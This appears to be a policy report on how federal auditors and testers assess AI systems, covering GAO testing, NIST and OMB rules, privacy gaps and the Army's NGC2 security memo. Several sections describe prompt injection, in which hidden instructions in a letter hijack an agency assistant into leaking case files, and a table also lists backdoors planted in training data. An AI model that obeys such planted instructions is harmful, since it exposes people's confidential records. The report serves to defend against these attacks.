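In misuse testing, the user is the attacker, the victims are people outside the conversation, and the test succeeds when harmful content reaches the user. In a test of an agency's deployment, the user is usually an honest official. The attacker is someone who writes to the agency, breaks into its network, or works there and wants to see more than the job allows. That test succeeds when a file leaks, a record changes or the service stops. An earlier GAO report makes a related distinction between red teaming in cybersecurity, where teams generally look for weaknesses in an organization's infrastructure, and developers' later use of the term for testing generative models.

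The four chatbots GAO tested held no claimants' files and had no connection to an agency's email or databases. The investigators also used consumer accounts, and an agency may buy a version with different filters and logs. The test therefore doesn't show whether a claimant's letter could make a benefits office's assistant send out ten case files, which a model could do even if it refused every request about weapons.

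A rule against helping with bombs and a rule against disclosing another claimant's details can both depend on the model's trained tendency to follow them. GAO's investigators overcame that tendency on four platforms, so an agency would be unwise to rely on such a rule alone to protect confidential files.

### How to run such a test on an agency's system

In a short briefing, GAO asked what agencies should do about malicious use as generative AI becomes part of their IT systems. Covert tests of those systems would help, but they would require four things that GAO mostly didn't need, or could handle more simply, when it tested public chatbots.

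Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, but testers would need permission to test an agency's assistant, which sits behind staff logins on a network that may belong to a contractor. A senior official and any company that hosts the system would have to approve the test in writing. The test can still be covert if the people who monitor the network don't know about it. Covert tests have worked for ordinary software. CISA's testers got into a federal agency through an unpatched web server and a phishing attack, and the agency did not notice for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Auditors have also run such tests. The Commerce Department's inspector general simulated an attack on the bureau that oversees export controls and found that the bureau did not detect or respond to it effectively, according to FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack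 Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses*.

They would also have to agree on which systems they may attack, which actions are off limits and when they must stop. Planting fake case files among the real ones would let them prove a leak without reading anyone's records. GAO's rule of stopping at the first success would not suit the agency, which needs to find as many weaknesses as it can.

Tests should cover what happens after a break-in. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes recent CISA tests of two infrastructure organizations, one of which stopped the first intrusion within minutes. The testers then continued as if they had got in, and eventually reached sensitive systems at both organizations. Testers could do the same with an AI assistant by making it follow a malicious instruction, then checking which files it can open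 and whether anyone notices. This would show how much damage a hijacked assistant could do, however hard it is to hijack.

Findings from a test of an agency's system would be harder to handle safely than GAO's were. GAO's investigators could redact the dangerous text they obtained, but testers of an agency's system might obtain a working attack on a live service and, if something went wrong, copies of real records. They should keep both in a restricted place and tell the responsible official about any serious security flaw the same day. GAO's report came out about seven months after its tests began, and a delay like that would leave claimants' files exposed for far too long.

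The agency would also need a process for fixing the weaknesses that covert tests find, with a named person responsible for each fix, because the tests achieve little without one. The Transportation Security Administration set up a process in 2015 to deal with weaknesses in airport screening, but GAO later found that it had not yet resolved any of them, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. With an AI assistant, the agency can often start by removing a permission, such as the ability to send email without approval. Only the vendor can change the model itself, so the contract should require the vendor to help. The testers should then try again with new attacks.

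Congress has already required a version of this arrangement for ordinary cybersecurity. Under a 2022 act, the Department of Veterans Affairs had to respond to an independent assessment of its systems with a plan for repairs, and GAO had to evaluate both. Despite that scrutiny, the department had not carried out some of GAO's cybersecurity recommendations by July 2025.

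## The rules auditors test against, and the privacy gaps GAO found in them

Auditors judge an agency's AI system against laws, policies and accepted practices, so they have trouble reporting a weakness that none of these covers. Officials wrote most federal security rules before agencies used language models. OMB has since added rules for AI, but GAO found in March 2026 that these rules left privacy gaps, including in how to audit a model that contains sensitive data.

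### The parts of an audit finding

Federal auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The latest revision applies to performance audits (reviews of how well a programme works) that began on or after December 15, 2025. The Yellow Book's *Requirements* for evidence divide a finding into up to four parts: the criterion (what should be happening), the condition (what is happening), the cause of the difference, and the effect (the harm that results or could result).

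Suppose the benefits office's policy requires someone to read its AI assistant's logs every week, and an auditor finds that nobody has read them for five months. The policy is the criterion and the unread logs are the condition. The cause might be that the person who did the job left and the office never replaced them. The effect is that a hijacked assistant could send out case files for months before anyone noticed. The auditor would probably recommend assigning someone to read the logs.

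Suppose the auditor's specialists hide instructions in 100 test letters and the assistant follows six of them. The condition is clear and the effect could be serious, but no government-wide rule appears to set a maximum success rate for such attacks. The office could reply that it met every requirement and that a senior official knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

The auditor would still have options, because GAO accepts many kinds of criteria, including contracts, technical standards, expert opinion and the performance of other organizations. If the vendor had promised that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, the auditor could cite that promise. An audit can also describe a situation without judging it against any criteria. But a finding based on a written requirement is much harder for an agency to dispute, because auditors can presume that a law or policy is a suitable criterion,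 while they may have to defend an expert's opinion as relevant, reliable and objective.

Under the Yellow Book, evidence that auditors observe or inspect themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and an unbiased outsider is generally a better source than the managers under audit. The 100 letters would be better evidence of whether the assistant ignores hidden instructions than an interview in which the office's security chief said it does.

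### How the benefits office gets its authorization

The office can't put its assistant into regular use until a senior official grants an authorization to operate. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the process. The office first prepares, which includes choosing the people who will carry out the process. It then categorizes the system, selects controls, implements them, has them assessed, seeks authorization and monitors the system in use. NIST (2024) defines controls as countermeasures that protect a system and its information or manage privacy risks.

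To categorize the assistant, the office asks how much harm would follow if its information were leaked, altered or unavailable. Federal standards rate each kind of harm as low, moderate or high. A leak of claimants' bank details could do serious harm, so the office rates confidentiality as moderate, and it gives the accuracy of benefit records the same rating. If the assistant broke down for a day, clerks could answer letters themselves, so availability is low. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, which makes it moderate. These ratings measure how bad a failure would be but not how likely it is, so a new tool that makes the assistant easier to hijack might not change them.

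The office next selects its controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which has a standard set for each level: about 150 controls and refinements for low, 290 for moderate and 370 for high. The office can adjust the set if it explains why. Its engineers then put the controls in place and record how. For example, they might let the assistant open only the files that the clerk using it may open, and log every search.

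An assessor then checks whether the controls work. NIST calls for an independent assessor or team for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. The assessor must be impartial but may work for the same agency, so this standard of independence is weaker than an inspector general's. NIST's standard set of controls includes a penetration test only for high-impact systems. The office could add one for its moderate-impact system, but it could also let clerks start using the system without anyone having tried to break into it.

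The authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. If the official signs, auditors can also use those dates, because a missed date is easy to prove.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and its results help the official decide whether to keep the system authorized. After a vendor updates the model, the assistant might be more likely to follow instructions in a stranger's letter even though its accounts, servers and logs look the same, so an assessor who repeated only the old checks would miss the change.

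### What a FedRAMP assessment covers

The office will probably rent its model from a cloud company, whose service has its own review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). GSA runs FedRAMP so that many agencies can reuse one assessment. In the traditional process, the cloud company hires an accredited third-party assessor, who checks its security controls and, for moderate- and high-impact services, runs a penetration test. Since 2025, GSA has also been developing a faster route with more automated checks.

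The assessor's independence is limited because the company under review pays the assessor. Accreditation helps, since an assessor who passes bad work could lose their accreditation and all their other FedRAMP customers.

The bigger limitation for the benefits office is that the assessment would not normally cover the case files, the instructions to the assistant or the permission to send email that the office adds later. A FedRAMP penetration tester might try to break into the cloud service from outside, or to reach one customer's data from another customer's account. A claimant's letter could exploit the office's additions without breaking any of the cloud company's controls, so the office has to test its finished assistant itself.

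### What M-25-21 adds for high-impact AI

OMB's main rules for high-impact AI are in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. They would apply to an assistant whose output is a principal basis for deciding who keeps a benefit, but might not apply to one that only drafts replies to letters.

The memo sets seven minimum practices. An agency must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the AI in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no waiver or exemption, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

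Pre-deployment tests have to reflect "expected real-world outcomes". An agency without access to the model, code or data must test another way, such as by sending the service questions and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Neither method has to include an attack. The benefits office could meet the requirement by running 1,000 ordinary letters through its assistant and recording the errors, without trying any hidden instructions. With the second method, it would also depend on the vendor to run the test honestly.

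The required independent review must be done by someone inside the agency who did not help develop the AI. The reviewer looks for gaps in the impact assessment but doesn't have to test the AI itself. The comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who can proceed despite them. The comments must stay on file, so an auditor has strong evidence if, for example, a reviewer warned about hidden instructions and the official signed without responding.

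An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows. These requirements give auditors plenty of documents to check.

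Pilots are easier to exempt. The chief AI officer must certify and track each one, people should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should apply the minimum practices where practicable. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but the memo sets no numerical limit for either, so an auditor would struggle to prove that an 18-month pilot with 2,000 clerks broke this rule. Yet a hijacked assistant could do as much damage in a pilot as in a permanent system.

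An agency can also avoid all seven practices by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Veterans Affairs faces a dispute over whether its clinical chat tools are high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Where agencies follow that advice, auditors will mostly have to rely on the general security and privacy rules.

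M-25-21 separates accepting AI risk from authorizing a system to operate, so different officials may sign for each. The memo lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the sources of AI risk, which covers a letter that tricks the assistant into misjudging a claim. But its definition of AI risk doesn't include risks to the privacy and security of data that goes into a model, so a letter that tricks the assistant into sending out case files is largely a matter for the authorization process. With responsibility for a hijacked assistant split this way, each official could reasonably assume that the other had dealt with it.

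Other parts of the memo narrow this gap. The impact assessment must cover effects on privacy, and agencies must monitor for harm to the AI's security where feasible. The memo also directs agencies to update their authorization processes for AI where necessary, but lets them decide the details.

### Attacks that the general controls cover and miss

NIST's catalogue of controls applies to AI systems as it does to any other federal system. It dates from 2020, before agencies had assistants that read letters and act on them. GAO's example of how the catalogue mentions AI is a control on malicious code, which describes AI as a way to detect such code. The controls still give an AI system considerable protection, but they are better at limiting the damage from an attack than at making the model resist it.

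| Attack on the benefits assistant | Where general controls help | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a clerk's stolen password | Second login checks, prompt closure of old accounts | Little, since this works as it does with other software |
| A clerk asks for files they have no right to see | Access rules for each user | The assistant may search through its own account, which can open everything |
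| A claimant hides instructions in a letter | Fewer permissions, approval before sending, logs | How often the model obeys |
| Someone alters the benefits manual | Limits on who can edit it, records of changes | A false passage from someone with permission to edit |
| An attacker plants bad behaviour in the model's training data | Checks on suppliers | Behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, in a model the office can't inspect |
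| A user coaxes out personal details from the training data | Rules on which data may go into training | Details that remain in the model after the office deletes the original record |

A malicious instruction hidden in a letter is the hardest case. The catalogue includes a control on checking inputs, but such an instruction can look like any other sentence. An assessor could confirm that the office checks the format and size of every letter and mark the control as satisfied without learning anything about whether the assistant can be hijacked.

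An imaginative assessor could test a system with hidden instructions under the catalogue's controls on penetration testing and on the flow of information out of a system. But an assessor who is short of time will probably do only what the usual procedure requires, so two agencies could report the same control as satisfied after very different tests.

### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

NIST is trying to close this gap with overlays, which adapt the general controls to a particular kind of system. It has proposed five, one each for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers. They would cover parts that ordinary software doesn't have, such as training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds).

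NIST published a concept paper in August 2025. It planned to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October, and then work through the overlays one at a time. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and took comments until February 13. NIST (2026) described the outline as a discussion draft and asked whether its structure and level of detail were right.

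The fiscal year has since ended. NIST last updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), on October 20, 2026, to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in the project's name. The page still listed only the concept paper and the outline, not a full public draft of any overlay.

The order in which the overlays are developed also matters. Predictive AI, such as a model that scores claims for possible fraud, usually takes in records and produces a number. The benefits assistant reads letters from strangers and can send email, so the overlays for assistants and agents would help it more, but the page listed no outline for them.

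A finished overlay would make an auditor's job easier even if it were voluntary, because auditors can use technical standards as criteria. If the overlay called for testing with hidden instructions, an auditor could ask the benefits office why it hadn't done any. The office could reply that it had never adopted the overlay, so the finding would be stronger if OMB or the agency had made the overlay mandatory.

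### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

Auditors already have one guide written for AI, an accountability framework that GAO published in June 2021. It has 31 practices under four principles. Governance covers goals, responsibilities, staff and compliance with the law. Data covers the sources, reliability and security of the information a system uses. Performance covers whether the system does its job, and monitoring covers whether it keeps doing so. Each practice comes with questions for auditors to ask, procedures to follow and types of evidence to collect.

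An auditor examining the benefits assistant could start with practice 2.8, on data security and privacy, and ask whether anyone has assessed these for the assistant. Following GAO's procedure, the auditor would review the assessments to check whether their methods, test plans and results identify weaknesses, and how promptly the agency corrected them. An assessment that found no weaknesses could still fail this check if its test plan left out the letters.

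Under the performance principle, the auditor would ask whether the assistant works as intended and is robust enough. Experts at a GAO forum wanted agencies to give outside assessors test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code. The office could provide the first two, but it has no copy of a commercial model. GAO warned in 2021 that vendors may keep the workings of their systems secret.

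Practice 4.3 calls for written monitoring results and a record of any corrections. The auditor could pick one strange email from the assistant's logs and check the office's records to see whether anyone noticed it, found the letter that caused it, and then took away the assistant's permission to send email. The auditor would learn more about the office's monitoring this way than from reading its monitoring policy.

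The framework is voluntary, so an agency can ignore it without breaking a rule, but an auditor can still cite it as accepted practice. It predates ChatGPT, and only one of its 31 practices mentions security by name. An auditor who wants to know whether strangers can hijack an AI assistant has to take that question from another source.

### The privacy gaps GAO found in 2026

GAO began the audit for its report on AI and privacy (GAO-26-107681) in July 2024, planning to check what three agencies had done under a Biden executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced its main AI memos that April. After these changes, GAO instead compared OMB's guidance with a list of challenges from a panel of experts.

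The panel's 12 experts, three each from federal agencies, universities, nongovernmental organizations and industry, met online for three days in January 2025. One was Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of Humane Intelligence, which ran the Pentagon's medical exercise. The panel identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them.

Several of the risks can arise without an attacker. AI can combine datasets to identify people whose names were removed from them. It can infer sensitive facts, such as an illness, from records that look harmless. An agency can also use information for purposes people never agreed to. The experts said that red teams typically look for security weaknesses and may miss subtler privacy problems like these. For example, a red team might find no way to steal files from the benefits office but miss that the office uses the assistant to build profiles of every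 claimant.

Other privacy failures have ordinary causes. GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026) describes school districts that used AI to watch for threats on school-issued devices and accidentally revealed thousands of students' private data to reporters. The districts hadn't protected the data, a failure the general controls already address.

GAO set aside three challenges that OMB guidance couldn't reasonably fix: gaps in the law, the slow pace of legislation, and a widespread belief that privacy is unattainable. It compared the other ten with five OMB documents, including M-25-21, and two analysts had to agree on each rating. OMB had fully addressed two challenges, the lack of skilled federal staff and the difficulty of expanding AI systems while protecting privacy. It had partly addressed the other eight.

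| Challenge | What OMB's guidance includes | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing models with sensitive information | Tests before deployment, impact assessments | How to avoid exposing the data during an audit |
| Separating sensitive data from AI products | Tracking of datasets | How to store sensitive data apart from the rest |
| Best practices for reducing privacy risks | Privacy terms in contracts | Clear rules for AI that agencies build themselves |
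| Performance measures and incentives | Monitoring, incentives in contracts | Measures specific to privacy |
| Public understanding of AI | Published AI strategies | How to make sure people know what they are consenting to |
| Privacy-protecting technology | Access to software and infrastructure | Which privacy tools to use |
| Openness about the use of sensitive data | Published plans for managing risk | How to cover AI in privacy impact assessments |
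| Trade-offs between performance and privacy | Performance testing | How to weigh one against the other |

These ratings assess OMB's guidance, not how well agencies protect privacy. GAO rated staff skills as fully addressed because OMB tells agencies to train and recruit people, but a month later, GAO's audit of AI purchases reported that all five agencies it spoke to had trouble getting technical experts. A rating of "partly addressed" could mean that OMB had covered almost everything or almost nothing. GAO compared the challenges only with OMB's guidance, so NIST's publications, many of which are voluntary for agencies, may fill some of the gaps.

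GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks for agencies to consider when they update their AI policies. It also recommended that OMB either issue guidance on the eight partly addressed challenges or help agencies share information about them, for instance through the Chief AI Officer Council.

The first recommendation came late for many agencies, because M-25-21 required agencies to finish updating those policies by December 29, 2025. For the second, sharing information would be quicker than issuing new guidance and might help agencies just as much. It would help auditors less, since an agency can ignore advice from a council meeting more easily than a requirement in an OMB memo.

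GAO sent OMB its preliminary ratings and asked why the gaps existed. As of January 2026, OMB had identified no other guidance that would fill them, and it did not comment on the draft report. The report therefore has a criterion, a condition and a possible effect, that agencies might expose sensitive data, but it doesn't establish a cause. OMB may have thought its existing rules were enough, lacked the staff, or decided that more rules would slow AI adoption, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

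### Auditing a model that contains sensitive data

The auditing gap matters most for later security evaluations. Experts on GAO's panel said it can be hard to judge how well a model performs without using sensitive information. An auditor testing whether the benefits assistant reveals one claimant's details to another has to give it files containing such details. Real files make the test most realistic, but they could leak through the assistant's answers, the auditor's notes or the vendor's logs.

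M-25-21 offers little help with this. One of its suggested methods, sending test data to the vendor, could give claimants' files to another company. The memo does warn that models can reveal details of the data used to develop them, and that agencies shouldn't assume a model carries the same privacy risks as that data. This is sensible, but an agency needs to test the model to learn its risks, and the memo doesn't explain how to do so safely.

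Without guidance, an agency's privacy office might refuse to let auditors use real files, or spend months deciding. The auditors could use invented files instead. These are good enough for testing hidden instructions, but much worse for checking whether a model memorized real people's details during training or can identify a claimant from a rare illness and a postcode. If the auditors can't test at all, they have to rely on documents and interviews, which the Yellow Book generally treats as less reliable than direct observation.

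Technical tools can solve part of the problem. One that the experts mentioned is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's record. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

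The number ε sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0.5, including one claimant's file can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, so an outsider who sees the result learns little about whether the file was included.

An auditor might want to publish how many claimants' files the assistant mishandled. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most one, so a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. That noise hardly matters if the true count is 700, but if a small office mishandled three files, the published figure could easily be zero or six. The experts warned about this trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The method also protects only what the auditor publishes, and someone still has to open the files to count the errors.

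OMB could answer the practical questions through guidance, without new technology. It could state when auditors may use real records, where they must run the test, whether the vendor may keep any of the data and when the auditors must delete their copies. Until it does, each agency and its auditors have to set their own terms, which may differ. Two inspectors general could reach opposite conclusions about similar assistants because one tested with real files and the other with invented ones, and neither could cite an OMB rule to show that the other had used the wrong method.

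## The Army's security assessment of its NGC2 prototype

On September 5, 2025, the official responsible for authorizing the Army's new battlefield platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any user could open everything on it, nobody recorded what users did, and it ran applications the Army had never assessed for security. The platform was being built by a team that included Palantir and Microsoft and was led by the defence company Anduril. The Army replied that the official had described an early prototype and that it had already fixed most of the problems. It has since greatly expanded the programme but has published almost nothing that would let outsiders check the fixes.

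### How much of NGC2 is AI

NGC2 collects information from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and gives commanders one shared picture of the battlefield. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) divides the platform into four layers and places the AI services in the data layer. Nobody has published a figure for how much of the platform is AI, but the Army's fiscal year 2026 budget request gives a rough idea.

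| Layer | What it contains | Request ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The tools soldiers and commanders use | 215 | 6% |
| Data | A common source of data, with analytic and AI services | 140 | 4% |
| Infrastructure | Cloud computing, storage and other hardware | 1,211 | 37% |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links | 1,742 | 53% |

These shares don't show how much a commander relies on AI, because radios cost more than software and some of the applications also use AI. But most of NGC2 is ordinary computing and communications equipment, and none of the reported findings concerned an AI model.

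### What the authorizing official found

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote the memo. As the prototype's authorizing official, he was responsible for judging whether its remaining risk was acceptable. The Army has not released the memo, but the news outlet Breaking Defense obtained a copy and Reuters later saw it. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) gives the fullest account.

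"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

The first of these problems was permissions. Anyone with an account could open every application and all the data, regardless of their clearance or whether their job required it. A supply clerk, or someone who had stolen the clerk's password, could have read intelligence reports meant for a handful of officers.

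This also made every account worth stealing. Suppose 1,000 people use the platform and each has a 0.1% chance of having their password stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If any account opens everything, that is also the chance that a thief can read all the data. If each account opened only the twentieth of the data that its owner needed, one theft would expose a twentieth.

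The platform also kept no log of users' actions. A disloyal clerk could have copied files for months with little risk of being traced, and investigators would have struggled to work out what an intruder took after a break-in. The Army would also find it hard to prove that nobody had misused the prototype before September.

Chiulli also found that NGC2 was hosting some third-party applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

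Long lists of flaws usually come from automatic scanners, which flag code that looks unsafe and include false alarms and duplicates. The 600 or more flaws in the three applications may therefore have been less dangerous than the 25 in the other one. But a single serious flaw can let an intruder run their own commands inside an application. If the platform has few internal barriers, the intruder may then be able to reach the rest of it.

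The weaknesses were worse in combination because an intruder could get in through a badly written application, read everyone else's data and leave no record. Chiulli thought the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access" justified the "very high risk" rating.

As far as the published accounts show, the Army's review was a control assessment, not a red-team exercise. The accounts don't mention anyone breaking into the prototype, so the rating is an expert's judgement of what an attacker could do. But the finding on permissions hardly needs an attack to support it, because an assessor can log in with an ordinary account and check what it can access.

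Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, which broke the news, also quotes Chiulli attributing the deficiencies to "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight or a process for it.

### Why a secure model would not have helped

Suppose the Army had connected an AI assistant to this prototype to answer questions from its data. If a supply clerk asked where a neighbouring brigade would be the next day, the assistant would find the classified plan and summarize it. It would be working as intended, without any attack on the model, because the platform's rules let the clerk read the plan. Even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would leak the plan, and the clerk could also open the file directly.

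With proper permissions, an attacker who hijacked the clerk's assistant would get only supply records. Ordinary software outside the model has to check those permissions, so that a cleverly worded message can't override them. Logs would help investigators find the message that caused the attack.

The unassessed applications could also feed false data to an AI service. An intruder who controlled one might change the reported position of a unit, and the AI service would pass the false position on to a commander even if the service itself worked perfectly.

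Access control has limits because a general's AI assistant needs to see a lot of information, and anyone who hijacks it can misuse all of it. The Army therefore still has to test how well its models resist attack, but spending months on those tests would make little sense while any stolen password opened every file.

### What the Army and the companies replied

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the "normal process" of development had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said on October 3 that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

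According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, the Army also said its repairs had let a planned exercise, Ivy Sting, go ahead "without delay" on September 15, ten days after the memo.

Much of this is reasonable. The Army had signed the 11-month, $99.6 million prototype contract only that July, according to Defense Daily. Prototypes are expected to have faults, and it is far better for an assessor to find them before a whole division depends on the system, so Chiulli's memo may have worked as it should.

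But only Anduril's statement covered everything he found, and it gave no details. Garciga's remark about one remaining application suggests progress on the flaws in the code, but it doesn't show whether a supply clerk could still open the intelligence reports. Even if Palantir's answer is true, the complete system could have lacked working permissions, because those depend on how the builders put the parts together.

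"Mitigated" is also vague. It could mean that the Army fixed a flawed application or only disconnected it, and that it built proper permissions or only let fewer people into the September exercise. Any of these might have been sensible for one exercise, but disconnecting applications and keeping people out does not solve the security problems of a platform that the Army wants to give to most of its divisions.

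At least one remark suggested that work on permissions was unfinished. Speaking to reporters that October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. This kind of control decides what people may open by comparing facts about them, such as clearance and unit, with labels on the data. Rey was talking about Army data in general, and the Army could have added simpler limits to NGC2 by then. But his question suggests that the Army was still working out how to label its data, which it would have to do before attribute-based control could work.

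### The evidence since then

In February 2026, Palantir announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency had authorized a version of its cloud service to run on local servers and equipment in the field. The authorization is some evidence from outside the Army about Palantir's part of the system, but it does not cover the other companies' applications or how NGC2 assigns permissions.

The Army also planned to use red teams to test whether an enemy could locate troops in the 4th Infantry Division, which was trying out the prototype, from their radio signals. Breaking Defense's *What's next for Army's ambitious Next Gen C2 effort* (2025) quotes the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, as saying that the red teams would "check our electromagnetic signatures". This test would not show whether the network limited which files each user could open.

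The Army's test command wrote a detailed evaluation of an exercise held in January and February 2026. GAO's summary of the evaluation is mostly positive and mentions advances in the AI applications. It also lists reviewing system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests. Earlier reviews may have taken place, but the testers evidently still had more to review five months after the memo.

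Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) is the best public account of current practice. It was published in August, after the Army invited reporters to watch NGC2 in a mock battle in California. By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the platform. Security teams keep scanning afterwards, and Army Cyber Command, which defends the service's networks, has assessed the platform's defences alongside its tests.

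During one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios did not report what the investigators found. If the account is right, the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the platform, which is an improvement since September 2025.

The Army has also made logging in easier. Ellis said that soldiers used to have to type long passwords repeatedly, in gloves, inside moving vehicles. They now log in once, with other security checks running in the background. This is probably the right decision, since people under fire will work around a control that gets in their way. But a captured tablet may already be logged in, which makes the limits on each account more important.

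This evidence shows that the Army has a process for dealing with the right problems, but most of it comes from officials responsible for the programme. The Army could publish better evidence without helping an enemy, such as how many of the 40-odd applications have passed assessment and whether testers using ordinary accounts tried and failed to open restricted data. It would not have to name an application or describe a flaw.

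### The programme's growth

The memo does not seem to have slowed NGC2. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, which will carry data, applications and AI models through the company's Lattice software. Palantir remains a partner. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that this work falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Nine companies then shared $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). These applications will add to the code that needs assessing, and outside applications were one of the weak points Chiulli found.

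The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. After the mock battle, Ellis called the platform "functional but not optimized," according to the US Army's *Army leaders*.

Congress has been more cautious. The final version of its defence policy bill for fiscal year 2026 would withhold half of NGC2's funding until the Army explained its plans for procurement, testing, integration and fielding, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. The testing plan could cover security, but the published summary doesn't mention it.

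GAO's audit did not settle the matter either, because the auditors examined the schedule and costs and didn't test the platform's security. They worked from January 2025 to August 2026, a period that includes the memo and the repairs, and they read the Army's test results, but the memo doesn't appear in their report. They noted that the Army rated Anduril's prototype as having low technical risk, partly because it continued earlier work. That rating is compatible with Chiulli's view, since a system that is easy to build can still be easy to break into.

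### An evaluator inside the Army

Chiulli had an official duty to judge Anduril and Palantir's product, but he worked for neither company and was in a different office from the one running the programme. This position gave him enough independence to write a blunt memo and access that an outside auditor would have needed months to get.

Garciga was not independent of the Army, which owned NGC2 and wanted it quickly. He said that his office had helped "the program office and vendor" sort through the vulnerabilities and reduce them (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). That help was useful and is probably one reason the repairs were quick, but it meant that the office vouching for the repairs had also helped to make them. An inspector general could have retested the platform without having any stake in the result.

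The same arrangement explains why the public needed a leak to learn of the memo. An authorizing official writes for the people who build, run and approve a system. Nobody was required to send the memo to Congress, whereas the Secretary of Defense must forward the inspector general's semiannual reports. The government's public list of AI uses also leaves out the Defense Department. The Army had a good reason to keep the memo private in September, when an enemy could have used a description of the unrepaired weaknesses. That reason weakened with each repair, but the Army described the repairs publicly only after a reporter had the memo.

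None of this appears to have hurt Chiulli's career. The US Army's *U.S. Army Chief Information Officer* page lists him as acting chief information officer, the job his supervisor held when Chiulli wrote the memo.

Future assessors may be closer to the people who want the system. The US Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025), issued by the chief information officer's office in July 2025, lets corps commanders appoint authorizing officials for some systems used in operations. This is reasonable in one respect, because a commander in a war can't wait for an office in Washington and will suffer the consequences if the network fails. But I Corps is the first unit due to receive NGC2 under the new contract, and if the policy applies there, its commander could choose the official who decides whether the platform is safe enough to use.

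## The Agriculture inspector general's inspection of AI cybersecurity

In May 2026 the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reported that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had no authorization to operate. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (number 50801-0018-12), covered the whole department, whereas the Army's assessor had examined one prototype and found specific faults in it. The Agriculture inspectors worked from records and interviews, and nothing in the report suggests that they attacked or scanned a system. The report therefore provides a lot of evidence about how the department manages its AI but very little about how easily anyone could break into it.

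The Agriculture Department uses AI to identify supply-chain risks, estimate yearly corn and soybean yields and make recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls*. Someone who saw a yield estimate before publication could trade on it, and someone who could alter the permit tool's recommendations might get a permit they shouldn't have.

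### How the inspectors worked

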